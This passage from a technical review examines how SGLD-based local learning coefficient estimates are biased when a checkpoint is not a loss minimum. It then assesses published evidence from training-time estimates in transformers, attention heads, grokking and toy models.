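The gap between the equilibrium estimate and the chain's estimate is also large at a much smaller sampling scale. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied transformers with 2.65 million parameters in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Suppose we sample around a checkpoint of that size with t = 30, ε = 0.00005, γ = 0.01 and 4,000 steps, and discard the first 2,500. Flat directions would need about 4 million steps to equilibrate. If the loss is again linear, with a squared gradient length of 0.01 (a typical gradient of about 0.00006 per parameter), the equilibrium estimate is −900, but the chain returns about −0.7. These figures are not a prediction for a real network, because the noise alone would have moved each parameter by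 about 0.4 by then, and a real loss is unlikely to stay linear over that distance.

A short chain can therefore do some good. Take the two directions of the earlier example with t = 100 and γ = 1. One has curvature 1 and no gradient, so its LLC is 0.5. The other is flat, now with a gradient of 0.01. With ε = 0.001, the formulas give these expected values:

| Steps k | Curvature term | Slope term | Estimate at step k |
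|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.205 | −0.002 | 0.203 |
| 20 | 0.444 | −0.010 | 0.434 |
| 100 | 0.508 | −0.049 | 0.459 |
| 1,000 | 0.508 | −0.394 | 0.114 |
| 10,000 | 0.508 | −0.993 | −0.485 |

After about 100 steps, the chain has settled in the curved direction but barely moved in the flat one, so the estimate is close to 0.5. It falls to 0.11 at about 1,000 steps and is negative at about 10,000. On a slope, a longer chain makes the estimate worse, whereas at a true minimum its only drawback is the extra compute.

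The curvature term settles at 0.508, slightly above its equilibrium value of 0.495, because the steps have a finite size. The noise moves the sampler a full step outwards before the loss gradient can pull it back, so the samples spread too widely. In a quadratic direction the curvature term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε(th + γ)/4), and the chain diverges once ε(th + γ) exceeds 4. Cai tested the same effect on the one-parameter loss u². For two step sizes, the theory predicts 0.526 and 0.556, and the simulated chains gave 0.528 and 0.555.

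### Gradients along curved directions

Stopping early works in the table because the gradient and the curvature lie in different directions. If they lie in the same direction and γ is much smaller than th, the contribution at step k is approximately

½ · (1 − t·g²/h) · (1 − (1 − εth/2)^(2k)).

The last factor grows from 0 to 1 as the chain converges and multiplies both the curvature term and the slope term, so a shorter chain or a smaller step shrinks the signal and the bias in the same proportion. If t·g² exceeds h, the contribution is negative at every chain length.

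In any direction that does not curve downwards, the size of the slope term at step k is at most t²g²εk/2. Summed over all directions, this bound is t²‖g‖²εk/2, which takes a single pass over the data to compute. For the ResNet18 settings, it is about 6,100 times the squared gradient length. The gradient has to come from the full dataset because the noise in a small batch inflates its squared length, so Cai records the full-data gradient.

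The ceiling fails where the loss curves downwards, because the displacement then grows exponentially. A finite chain still returns a finite estimate there, even where no equilibrium exists. With the ResNet18 settings and no gradient, a single direction would contribute about −0.15 at curvature −0.1, −6.5 at curvature −1, and −96 at curvature −2. A few directions of strong negative curvature can therefore dominate the estimate at a saddle point.

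### Sweeps on a loss with a known coefficient

Cai varied the sampler's settings on the loss u²·v², whose learning coefficient is 1/2 with multiplicity 2. Cai ran each setting five times with t = 10,000 and chains of 100,000 steps, discarding the first 30% of each chain. The restoring force pulled towards the checkpoint (0.2, 0.2), where the loss is 0.0016 and the gradient is not zero, so the checkpoint is not a minimum.

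Cai's figures use the minimum of the loss as the reference, which is known only because the example is artificial. The standard estimator would use the loss at the checkpoint instead, which lowers the estimate by 0.0016 × 10,000 = 16. The last column of the table gives the lowered estimates.

| Radius (1/√γ) | γ | Estimate relative to the true minimum | Standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 1.73 ± 0.11 | −14.3 |
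| 0.1 | 100 | 0.49 ± 0.09 | −15.5 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | −15.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.38 ± 0.08 | −15.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | −15.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 ± 0.07 | −15.6 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.07 | −15.6 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.39 ± 0.07 | −15.6 |

The standard estimate stays at −15.6 as γ falls from 4 to 0.0004. This plateau shows only that the sampler reaches the valley floor whenever the restoring force is weak enough, and that the checkpoint was a fixed height above it. It doesn't show that the settings are good, though researchers often read a plateau that way. If the network had another hundred ordinary curved directions at their minimum, each contributing about 0.5, the total would be about 34, which would look plausible.

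Chain length explains part of the plateau. With Cai's default step size, ε = 10⁻⁵, the chain needs about 200,000 steps to relax along flat directions at γ = 1 and 20 million at γ = 0.01. Beyond a radius of 1 or 2, the chain ends before the restoring force has much effect, so weakening the force further doesn't change the estimate. Cai warns that the plateau does not prove that the estimate is independent of the radius. For a restoring force centred on the origin, Cai's formula for a chain at equilibrium is approximately ½ − 1/(log(16t/γ²) − 0.58), which gives 0.43 at a radius of 2 and 0.46 at a radius of 50. The measured values don't show this rise.

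Cai also varied the step size at a radius of 2. The swept quantity was the product of t and half the step size, from 0.0001 to 1.0, which corresponds to these values of ε:

| Step size ε | Estimate relative to the true minimum |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.31 ± 0.80 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.30 ± 0.25 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.33 ± 0.17 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.35 ± 0.08 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 ± 0.04 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.45 ± 0.07 |
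| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.52 ± 0.12 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.57 ± 0.14 |

At the smallest step, the chain ends while still descending from the checkpoint. At larger steps the estimate rises steadily because the finite step size spreads the samples too widely. The estimate closest to the true coefficient of 1/2 comes from ε = 10⁻⁴, where Cai reports severe instability. This instability is barely visible in the table's averages, but a variance-based estimate from the same chains jumps to 3.1 and then to 9.4 at the two largest steps. An accurate estimate can therefore result from cancelling errors, since finite temperature pulls this estimate below 1/2 and too large a step pushes it back up.

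In Cai's image classifiers, the standard estimate rose between the 40th and the 100th pass through the data in all 20 combinations of network and radius, and the rise was larger at larger radii. Cai set the radius to a multiple of the typical size of the checkpoint's weights, so γ differed between checkpoints. The estimate rose by about 48 at half the weight size, 121 at the weight size, 261 at twice that size and 417 at four times that size. The sampler's displacement per parameter stayed within about 1% of the radius, which is the spread expected at equilibrium in flat directions. These chains had therefore moved as far as the restoring force allowed, unlike those in the ResNet18 example.

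### Escaping to another solution

The chain can also leave the neighbourhood of the checkpoint entirely. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated exact coefficients for a network small enough to show what happens then, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The network compresses six input features into two dimensions and reconstructs them, so each feature has a weight vector in the plane. At several critical points, where the gradient is zero, the nonzero weight vectors form a regular polygon. The pentagon has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.06874, and the hexagon has a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819.

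Suppose a chain starts at the pentagon, escapes to the hexagon and settles there. The sampled loss is then about 0.04819 + 8.5/t, but the reference loss is still the pentagon's. The estimate is 8.5 − 0.0206·t, which is negative for t above about 414. At t = 1,000 it is −12.

A chain that escapes late is harder to spot. If it spends 10% of its recorded steps at the hexagon, the estimate at t = 1,000 is about 5.1 instead of 7. The pentagon then looks simpler than it is, even though the hexagon is the more complex solution.

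Discarding chains that fall below their starting loss is sensible at a point whose coefficient is known, because an escape there is clearly a failure of the sampler. At a checkpoint from the middle of training, chains should fall below their starting loss if the sampler is working correctly. Discarding those that do keeps only the chains that noise happened to move to higher loss, and their average depends on the rule for discarding.

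### Samplers that adapt the step to each parameter

In plain SGLD every parameter has the same step size, so the steepest direction limits how fast the sampler explores the others. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients, divides that parameter's step size by the square root of the average, and adjusts the noise to match. Parameters with smaller gradients therefore get larger step sizes.

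Hitchcock and Hoogland found this preconditioned version of SGLD the most effective of the five samplers in their benchmark of deep linear networks. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its chains diverged. The preconditioned version was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and its estimates varied less. It also ranked more pairs of networks correctly by their true LLC.

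They then estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer at checkpoints throughout training. Unlike plain SGLD, the preconditioned sampler gave consistent curves over training, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler failed visibly by returning undefined values, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates. In the linear networks, preconditioned estimates at step sizes that were too large were orders of magnitude above d/2, the highest value the LLC can take.

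Nobody knows the true values for the transformer, so this test measures only stability, and even a perfectly stable sampler can return the slope term. The benchmark contains only minima, so it gives no evidence about slopes. The finite-chain formula suggests that preconditioning may have a drawback. It speeds up the directions with small gradients, which are often the flat ones, and so narrows the gap between the time when curved directions settle and the time when the drift along flat ones becomes large. At a fixed preconditioner, the equilibrium distribution is the same as for plain SGLD, and so is the equilibrium slope term.

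### Remedies for negative estimates

Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ when an estimate is negative. Too large a γ reduces sensitivity, and they note that a smaller step or a shorter chain may leave the neighbourhood underexplored. They also recommend lengthening the chain until the sampled loss stops rising, because stopping too early makes the estimate too low. They warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can indicate significant underestimation.

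This advice is consistent when the checkpoint is a minimum of the loss. The sampled loss then rises from the checkpoint's value to a plateau, and the chain should reach that plateau without escaping the region around the checkpoint. For pathological cases, Lau and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the localization strength γ small and gradually lowering the step size while lengthening the chain.

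On a slope, halving the step size ε and doubling the chain length k leaves the slope term unchanged, because the drift along flat directions depends on the product εk. Each step does become more accurate, which helps against divergence and against escapes caused by large steps. Only reducing εk shrinks the bias, but then fewer curved directions have time to settle. With the ResNet18 settings, halving the chain to 1,500 steps would halve the slope term in flat directions, but a direction would need a curvature of about 1.5 or more to settle before the end, up from about 0.7.

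A larger γ has a similar drawback. It barely affects the drift until it is comparable to 2/(εk), which is about 3,500 in that example. Raising γ from 1 to 10, the top of the range Lau and colleagues recommend, would make almost no difference. Raising it to 10,000 would reduce the drift, but would also suppress the curvature term in every direction where th is well below 10,000, which here means a curvature below about 2.

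Curvature changes during training, so a step size that is stable at one checkpoint can be too large at another. The deep linear networks that shared a step size had this problem. For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler in a calibration run and used the same settings at every checkpoint so that the estimates would be comparable. Retuning at each checkpoint would avoid the problem, but differences between the estimates would then partly reflect changes in εk.

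### Which diagnostics can detect a non-minimum?

**Loss traces.** A loss trace records the loss at each step of the chain. At a minimum, the loss rises and then levels off. A loss that falls from the first step, or rises and then declines, is evidence of a slope, a saddle point or an escape. The trace has to include the beginning of the chain. In Cai's example, the loss drops from the checkpoint to the valley floor within roughly a thousand steps at the default step size, so discarding the first 30,000 steps removes the whole drop and leaves a flat trace. Variation between batches can also hide a small decline, because an estimate of −100 at t = 10,000 corresponds to a fall in loss of only 0.01.

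Step-size sweeps are good at finding numerical errors. At a minimum, a step that is too small typically makes the estimate too low, and one that is too large inflates it. With a gradient in flat directions, the estimate instead falls in proportion to ε once the curved directions have settled, so a sweep can reveal the slope. With a gradient in curved directions, the sweep can show a plateau at the wrong value, as it does near −15.6 for Cai's loss.

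**Temperature sweeps.** Varying t tests more directly whether the point is a minimum, because the LLC does not depend on t. With ε, γ and k fixed, the slope term grows with t in a short chain, as it does at equilibrium, so an estimate that falls as t increases is strong evidence that the point is not a minimum. A rising estimate is weak evidence either way, because a larger t also brings more weakly curved directions into the curvature term, which can hide the growing slope term. A moderate change does not prove that there is a slope, because at a singular minimum such as that of u²·v² the estimate approaches the LLC only logarithmically as t increases.

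Lau and colleagues recommend tuning the step size by the acceptance rate of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). For a small share of the steps, say one in twenty, the program computes the probability that MALA would have accepted the step, though SGLD takes it in any case. A low rate means that the steps are too coarse, and Lau and colleagues aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. The step size has to be decreased when the rate is below this range and increased when it is above. Their text gives the opposite rule, which contradicts their own explanation that a low rate signals numerical error.

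The acceptance rate cannot show that a point is not a minimum. On an exactly linear loss with no restoring force, the change in probability density and the asymmetry of the proposed step cancel, so the rate is 1 for every gradient and step size, even as the sampler drifts down the slope.

**Agreement between chains.** Independent chains from the same checkpoint all drift down the same slope, so their agreement shows only that the random error is small. After the first pass through the data, Cai's estimates were strongly negative, yet their standard deviation across the five networks was only about a tenth of the average's magnitude.

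The full-data gradient g is the most direct evidence of a slope. Together with t, ε and k, it gives a ceiling of t²‖g‖²εk/2 on the bias from the slope. If the ceiling is small compared with the estimate, the slope cannot have changed the result much, provided that the loss near the checkpoint is close to quadratic and does not curve downwards. If the ceiling is large, the bias may still be small, because part of the gradient may lie in steep directions where the sampler soon reaches the bottom. This check misses saddle points, which require second-derivative information to find.

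## What have estimates taken during training shown?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describes the LLC as a successful signature of a model's complexity that lets researchers observe transitions during training. The evidence comes from a small group of experiments in which researchers saved many checkpoints from a training run, ran the sampler at each one and plotted the estimates as a curve. They could not compare the estimates with true values, because the LLC does not exist at most of these checkpoints, but they could check whether the curve turns when something else about the network changes.

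### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed two transformers through training. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. Its attention heads let each position in a sequence draw on information from earlier positions. The first was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters, which learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The second had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression. In this task, each sequence contains input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the network has to infer the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next output.

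The experimenters smoothed each curve of estimates and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero, so a boundary can be a peak, a trough or a plateau. This divided each model's training into five stages. They then looked for changes in measurements that do not involve the sampler.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed in other measurements |
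|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach the best possible guess from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | The model starts to use token positions and learns common short phrases |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two heads in the first layer start to attend to the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two heads in the second layer learn to find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what followed it |
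| Language 5 | from 17,000 | Nothing significant |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | The model learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | The model learns to infer the rule from the earlier pairs |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Predictions get worse for unusually large inputs, and many weights in the final normalization layer go to zero |
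| Regression 5 | from 320,000 | Nothing significant |

The estimate fell during the third language stage and during the third and fourth regression stages. A fall is harder to attribute to the gradient than a rise is, because a shrinking gradient pushes the estimate up. A fall requires either a growing gradient or a real change in curvature. A change in curvature is plausible in the regression model, because once many normalization weights are zero, the output no longer depends on the parameters that feed into them. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. They have no full explanation, and the usual theoretical picture, in which networks move from simple solutions to complex ones, does not predict falls.

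The stages mostly reappeared when the experimenters repeated the training. In five runs of the language model with different random seeds, the first four stages appeared every time, and the last one split in two in three of the runs. All five runs of the regression model showed the same five stages. Hoogland and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice between steps and their logarithm, and the tolerance for counting a slope as zero.

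In the regression model, two of the four boundaries, at 1,000 and 40,000 steps, are clearly visible in the loss, so the estimate adds information mainly about the other two. The language model's boundaries are harder to see in the loss, so the estimate adds more there. Two measures of curvature, the largest second derivative of the loss and the Hessian trace (the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each parameter), did worse than the estimate on the regression model, revealing only one of its four boundaries.

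The match between stages and other changes is weaker evidence than the table might suggest. The experimenters drew the stages first and then searched for changes using several measurements for each model, so some changes would have matched any division of training into five parts. A comparison with randomly placed boundaries would show how many matches to expect by chance.

Carroll and colleagues also used in-context regression, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed set of M. When M was between 16 and 128, their transformers first approximated ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule, and later switched to a method that relies on memorizing the M rules. They propose that the networks reach ridge regression first because it is simpler, and switch because memorization is more accurate. Testing this requires the LLC of the ridge solution, but these networks only pass through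 it during training. So Carroll and colleagues estimated it at the end of training in networks with M of 362 or more, which keep approximating ridge regression until training ends.

The results mostly fit the explanation. The estimate for memorizing networks rose with M and crossed the ridge value at about the value of M where the temporary ridge phase starts to appear. But it levelled off above M = 32, where the researchers had expected it to keep rising. The method largely avoids the slope problem, but it assumes that the state one network passes through resembles the state where another ends. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear whether the solutions that influence training are the ones networks converge to.

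### Single attention heads and the claim about orderings

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* applies the estimator to parts of the same two-layer language model. The sampler moves the weights of one attention head and keeps all other weights fixed. This gives a weight-refined LLC, with one curve per head. Changing the data used to compute the sampler's loss, for example from general text to computer code, gives a data-refined LLC.

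The estimates for different heads followed similar curves at first and then diverged. The researchers grouped the heads by their curves using K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and separately classified them by what they do at the end of training. The groups matched the classes. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more phrases had higher estimates, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as matching brackets, had lower ones.

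Two heads that find earlier copies of a token had nearly identical estimates on general text, but one had a much higher estimate on code. The researchers predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. To test this, they switched off each head in turn and looked at the text on which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate, this text contained more punctuation and special characters. The test does not depend on the sampler, so it is good evidence that differences in estimates between heads contain real information.

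Restricting the sampler to one head makes the slope term smaller, because it removes the rest of the gradient from that term. Refining the estimate by changing the data, for example to code, can make the slope term larger, because training minimizes the loss on the training data instead. Even a fully trained network is therefore unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss used in a data-refined estimate.

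The researchers say they cannot guarantee the values of their estimates, but they see reason to believe that the ordering is correct. If one head has a higher estimate than another, they expect its true coefficient to be higher too. Ordering also matters for reading a curve, because saying that complexity rose between two checkpoints means ranking the later one higher.

At minima, there is some evidence that estimates can be in the right order even when their values are wrong. In the benchmark described earlier, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that estimates often rank deep linear networks correctly. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained networks that multiply a 100-dimensional input by two matrices whose product has rank at most r. The exact learning coefficient is −0.5r² + 100r. The curve fitted to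 the estimates had the terms −0.429r² + 87.3r, which are 13 to 14% too small in magnitude, but the estimates still correctly rise with r.

In another test, Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points, with inputs between −1 and 1 or in one of two narrower ranges. A polynomial of degree D is a regular model with D + 1 coefficients, so its LLC is (D + 1)/2, but the estimates were lower for all three ranges. A likely cause is that high powers of numbers between −1 and 1 are almost zero, so the loss hardly responds to the high-degree coefficients and a chain of 2,000 steps cannot detect them. Above degree 499, the data also no longer determine all the coefficients. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to the restricted inputs, on which different polynomials might agree and so make the model singular, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole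 interval. The estimator can miss a large part of the complexity of even a simple model at the end of training.

Away from a minimum, the claim about orderings has no clear meaning, because there are no true coefficients to put in order. The quadratic model suggests that the ordering of the estimates can depend on the sampler. Suppose that head A has curvature terms of 40 and a slope term of −5, while head B has curvature terms of 32 and no gradient. The estimates are 35 and 32, so A ranks higher. Suppose also that A's gradient lies in flat directions and that the curvature terms of both heads have already levelled off. If the sampling scale t doubles, A's slope term becomes −20 and its estimate falls to 20, while B's estimate stays at 32, so B ranks higher. An ordering at non-minima is therefore convincing only if it persists when t changes.

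*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to single heads, blocks of ordinary neurons, whole layers and the full model. It reports 49,588 finite estimates across training on synthetic strings of brackets, with a loss that counts only the closing brackets. The experimenters tuned the settings for heads at one checkpoint, after 2,000 steps, and then scaled them by hand for the larger parts. Estimates for a head and a layer therefore reflect different step sizes, restoring forces and chain lengths as well as different geometry, and ranking them against each other would mix these effects.

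### Grokking

In some tasks, a network memorizes its training examples quickly but learns to handle new ones only much later, often abruptly. This is called grokking. It is a good test for the LLC because the training loss is already close to zero during the delay, so it gives little sign of the coming change.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks to add two numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after division by 53. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input. It trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs for 100,000 passes, with a checkpoint every 100 passes. Over 100 random seeds, the average estimate rose to a peak after the network had memorized the training pairs, then fell while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed and accuracy on the memorized ones hardly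 changed. The pattern also appeared with other moduli, layer widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

The slope is unlikely to explain this fall. A squared error cannot be negative, so in the quadratic model the slope lowers the estimate by at most t times the training loss. Cullen and colleagues used t = 30, so with a training loss of 0.001 the slope could lower the estimate by at most 0.03. This makes the period after memorization in grokking the most convincing case of a mid-training estimate responding to a real change in the geometry of the loss.

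It is less clear that the LLC is needed to see this change. Cullen and colleagues also estimated the Hessian trace from random vectors. It rose and fell with the LLC estimate until the end of the grokking phase, after which the trace began to rise while the LLC estimate kept falling. The finite-chain formula offers a possible explanation. At their settings, the chain does not settle within 700 steps along directions with curvature well below 1. The curvature term of each such direction is proportional to its curvature, so these terms add up to a multiple of those directions' part of the trace. The chain does settle along steep directions, and each then contributes about 0.5 no matter how steep it becomes, so further sharpening raises the trace but not the LLC estimate.

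Cullen and colleagues also derived exact coefficients for networks of this type, which had been lacking for nonlinear networks. For a generic solution with p as the modulus and K hidden units, the formula is

λ = ½ · K · (3p − 1).

At p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is 80,896. The network has 162,816 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have a coefficient of 81,408. The formula subtracts only 1/2 for each hidden unit, because one can rescale a unit's incoming and outgoing weights against each other without changing the output.

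The experimenters found that estimates at the end of training grow in proportion to K and linearly with p, as the formula predicts. But the parameter count, 3pK, grows in the same way, so the test can hardly distinguish the formula from counting parameters. The experimenters did not compare the absolute values, which they interpret only up to a scale that depends on the estimator.

The formula may also not apply at this width. It counts 161,792 independent directions in which the loss should rise. At a solution with no error, the squared error cannot curve in more directions than there are output numbers, and the whole task has only 148,877 of these (2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each). On the training pairs alone, the limit is about 59,500. The formula assumes that every change to the network's function affects the loss, but many changes make no difference on any input the task allows.

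The exact values do not predict the fall in the estimate either. Cullen and colleagues find a coefficient between 2,783 and 27,136 in this example for a network that memorizes with its first layer frozen, well below the 80,896 for the solution that generalizes. This is the opposite of the order in the measured curve, although the comparison is not quite fair because freezing a layer removes many directions from the count. Cullen and colleagues also note that a solution that uses fewer distinct units has a lower coefficient. The generalizing solution would need to use fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 units for its coefficient to fall below the upper limit for memorization. The formulas describe idealized solutions, so they cannot confirm the height of the curve at any checkpoint between the two.

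Lakkapragada used the same task to test his proposal that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in its free energy. He based this on a law from chemistry, in which a reaction's rate depends exponentially on an energy barrier. He trained 500 networks and estimated the LLC before and after the transition in each of the 168 that grokked. The relation had the predicted direction, but the fit was weak. This is little evidence about the estimator's accuracy, since a weak fit could also result from the loss term in the free energy or from a wrong law.

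### Toy models with known transitions

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* examines a small model that learns to move towards a goal. In the first phase the model moves up or left with equal probability, in a later phase it always moves in one of these directions, and in the end it moves straight towards the goal. The estimated local learning coefficient rose rapidly at the transitions and was higher in later phases. In the first phase it was 28.4 ± 5.7 over 25 random seeds, so networks with the same behaviour had similar estimates. The regret, which measures how far the model falls short of the best possible behaviour, is roughly constant within a phase and changes quickly between phases, so the estimates confirm transitions that the regret already shows. Long plateaus also suit the estimator, because a network that has stopped improving is probably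 close to a point with zero gradient.

Chen and colleagues had found that the estimate changes suddenly when a network that compresses several features into two dimensions switches from one arrangement of features to another. Lakkapragada trained 60 such networks to test his law again, with 100 checkpoints in each run, and identified transitions as stretches in which the training loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease. This time, the relation between free energy and transition time was the opposite of what the law predicts. With a cruder method of finding transitions, the relation had the predicted direction, and he called the result inconclusive. Such tests depend heavily on how one decides when a transition takes place, which is also a problem for stages drawn from a smoothed curve.

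An informal experiment posted online in 2026 tested more directly whether the LLC tracks the formation of internal structure in this network. The experimenter trained the network with 20 random seeds and looked for a sudden jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, a measure of how fully the network uses its two dimensions. Only about a quarter of the runs had a clean jump. In those runs, the estimate was higher at the jump than at random points. But it did not respond when individual features appeared, which happened much earlier.

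The experimenter then changed the data so that the network kept only two features and went through no transition. The estimate drifted about three times as much as in the standard setup. This would be consistent with much of the drift coming from a shrinking slope term, but it could also reflect ordinary changes in curvature. The write-up includes no gradient norms or sampler settings to distinguish these explanations, and changing the data also changed the loss. The result is still a useful warning because most of the other experiments lack a control run in which no transition is expected.

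### Gradient norms and sampler settings

The last column of this table, multiplied by the squared length of the gradient, gives the previous section's upper bound on the slope's effect for the published settings.

| Experiment | t | γ | Step size ε | Steps | Slope ceiling per unit of squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language | 22 | 100 | 0.001 | 200 | 4.7 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 67 | 67 | 0.0003 | 5,000 | 67 |
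| Cullen and colleagues | 30 | 5 | 0.0001 | 700 | 29 |
| *Bridging Singular Learning Theory*, one head | 1.77 | 0.012 | 0.000025 | 160 | 0.006 |
| *Bridging Singular Learning Theory*, full model | 1.77 | 0.1 | 0.000005 | 210 | 0.002 |

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues report γ = 100 in their text but 200 in their table, and the higher value would halve the ceiling. In the regression model, the standard deviation of estimates across sampler seeds averaged 4.2, so the slope would stand out from this noise only if the squared gradient length exceeded about 0.06. The gradient norm at each checkpoint would show whether it did, but neither group plots it next to their estimates. Hoogland and colleagues plot the loss and the weight norm there, and Cullen and colleagues plot the loss, the accuracy and the Hessian trace. The slope plausibly had little effect on several of the curves,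 but these numbers do not prove it, particularly at checkpoints near saddle points, where the ceiling does not apply.

A low ceiling makes the estimate less sensitive to flat directions. In the language model, γ/t is 4.6, so a direction with curvature 4.6 contributes 0.25 instead of the usual 0.5, and much flatter directions contribute almost nothing. In the bracket experiment, a direction would need a curvature of more than about 140 to settle within 160 steps. These estimates respond mainly to the steeper directions of the loss, so their values should not be read as coefficients.

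Nobody has shown that the turns of a whole curve still appear when t, γ or ε changes. Hoogland and colleagues swept these settings for the regression model at its final checkpoint and tested the chosen settings at some earlier checkpoints. They also found that dataset size (above a threshold) and batch size made little difference, but varying either one does not change the slope term much. Cullen and colleagues kept their sampler settings fixed in all runs.

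The way the settings are chosen also favours smooth curves. Hoogland and colleagues recommend making γ as small as possible without letting chains escape to better solutions. At a non-minimum, this means raising γ until the sampler stops moving downhill, so the stable estimates they report partly result from this tuning. They also used the same batches and noise at every checkpoint, which removes some random variation between neighbouring checkpoints, although they found that the curve keeps its overall shape without this.

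Compute is one obstacle to a proper sweep. The estimates for the two-layer language model took about 200 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and each new combination of settings would take as long. It would be enough to start by repeating the regression curve, which takes up to 72 CPU-hours, at half and at twice the sampling scale. This would show whether the boundaries at 126,000 and 320,000 steps, the two that are not clearly visible in the loss, stay where they are.

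## Why are estimates during training often stable?

In the transformers that Hoogland and colleagues followed through training, estimates were stable at every stage when the restoring force was strong enough. This is unexpected because a sampler that starts on a slope should move downhill, and its estimate should fall as it goes. Hoogland and colleagues call it "a priori quite surprising" that the procedure works at all far from a minimum, and they describe the theoretical explanation as an open problem. They conjecture that the sampler may in effect respond to a different loss function, one for which the checkpoint is a critical point.

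Daniel Murfet, one of the group, described a similar idea in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. A network can be at a critical point for one internal structure while it keeps improving at something unrelated, such as memorizing the names of US presidents. The overall loss keeps falling, so its gradient is not zero, even though part of the network has settled. In 2025, Zhongtian Chen and Murfet turned this idea into a theorem about language models in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*.

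### Strong and weak patterns in the data

Chen and Murfet start from a table with one column for every context x (the tokens that come before) and one row for every continuation y. Each entry is √q(x)·q(y|x), where q(x) is the frequency of the context and q(y|x) is the probability that y follows it. Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simple tables, which Chen and Murfet call modes. Each mode combines one pattern over contexts with one pattern over continuations, and its singular value measures its strength.

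Suppose that one context in 10,000 is the word "Hong", that "Kong" always follows it, and that "Kong" never follows anything else. This pair is a mode by itself, and its singular value is √(1/10,000) = 0.01. A similar pair that is a hundred times rarer has a singular value of 0.001.

Chen and Murfet next choose a cutoff and keep only the strong modes. The result may contain negative "probabilities", so they take the probability distribution closest to the real one that the kept modes can produce, and call it the effective true distribution. A network that has learned the common patterns but not the rare ones is not at a minimum of its training loss, because learning the rare ones would lower it. The effective true distribution lacks the rare patterns, so the same network may be at a minimum of the loss on that distribution. Any checkpoint would be at a minimum if its own outputs served as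 the data, but the effective true distribution also has to resemble the real one.

Under this definition, an effective distribution usually does not exist, because the kept modes can rarely produce probabilities that add up to exactly 1 for every context. For example, if the cutoff drops the "Hong Kong" mode, the remaining modes give every continuation of "Hong" a probability of zero. The theorem still holds because its proof works for any second distribution that is close enough to the real one, whether or not it comes from modes.

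The paper's only experiment is a search for modes in text from the Pile, a large dataset for training language models. In the strongest mode for pairs of single tokens, a comma follows words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly". In another strong mode, "to" follows "in response" and "in order". The experiment gave every context the same weight regardless of its frequency, so these are not quite the modes of the theory. The comma mode has a singular value of 33.9, whereas no singular value of the weighted table can exceed 1. Chen and Murfet did not run a sampler, so they did not test their explanation of the stable estimates.

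### Two chains with the same noise

The theorem concerns two SGLD chains that start at the same checkpoint and receive the same random noise at every step. One chain computes its gradients on the real data and the other on the effective data. Any distance between the chains therefore comes from the difference between the two datasets.

The main condition is gradient insensitivity. Let L be the loss on the real data and L′ the loss on the effective data. The network is gradient-insensitive with constant A if

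‖∇L(w) − ∇L′(w)‖ < A

everywhere in the region that the chains visit. Chen and Murfet summarize the idea as "can't learn". A network that has no capacity left for memorizing rare pairs has almost no gradient towards them. They also argue that networks learn coarse distinctions before fine ones, so the gradient towards the fine ones is small at first.

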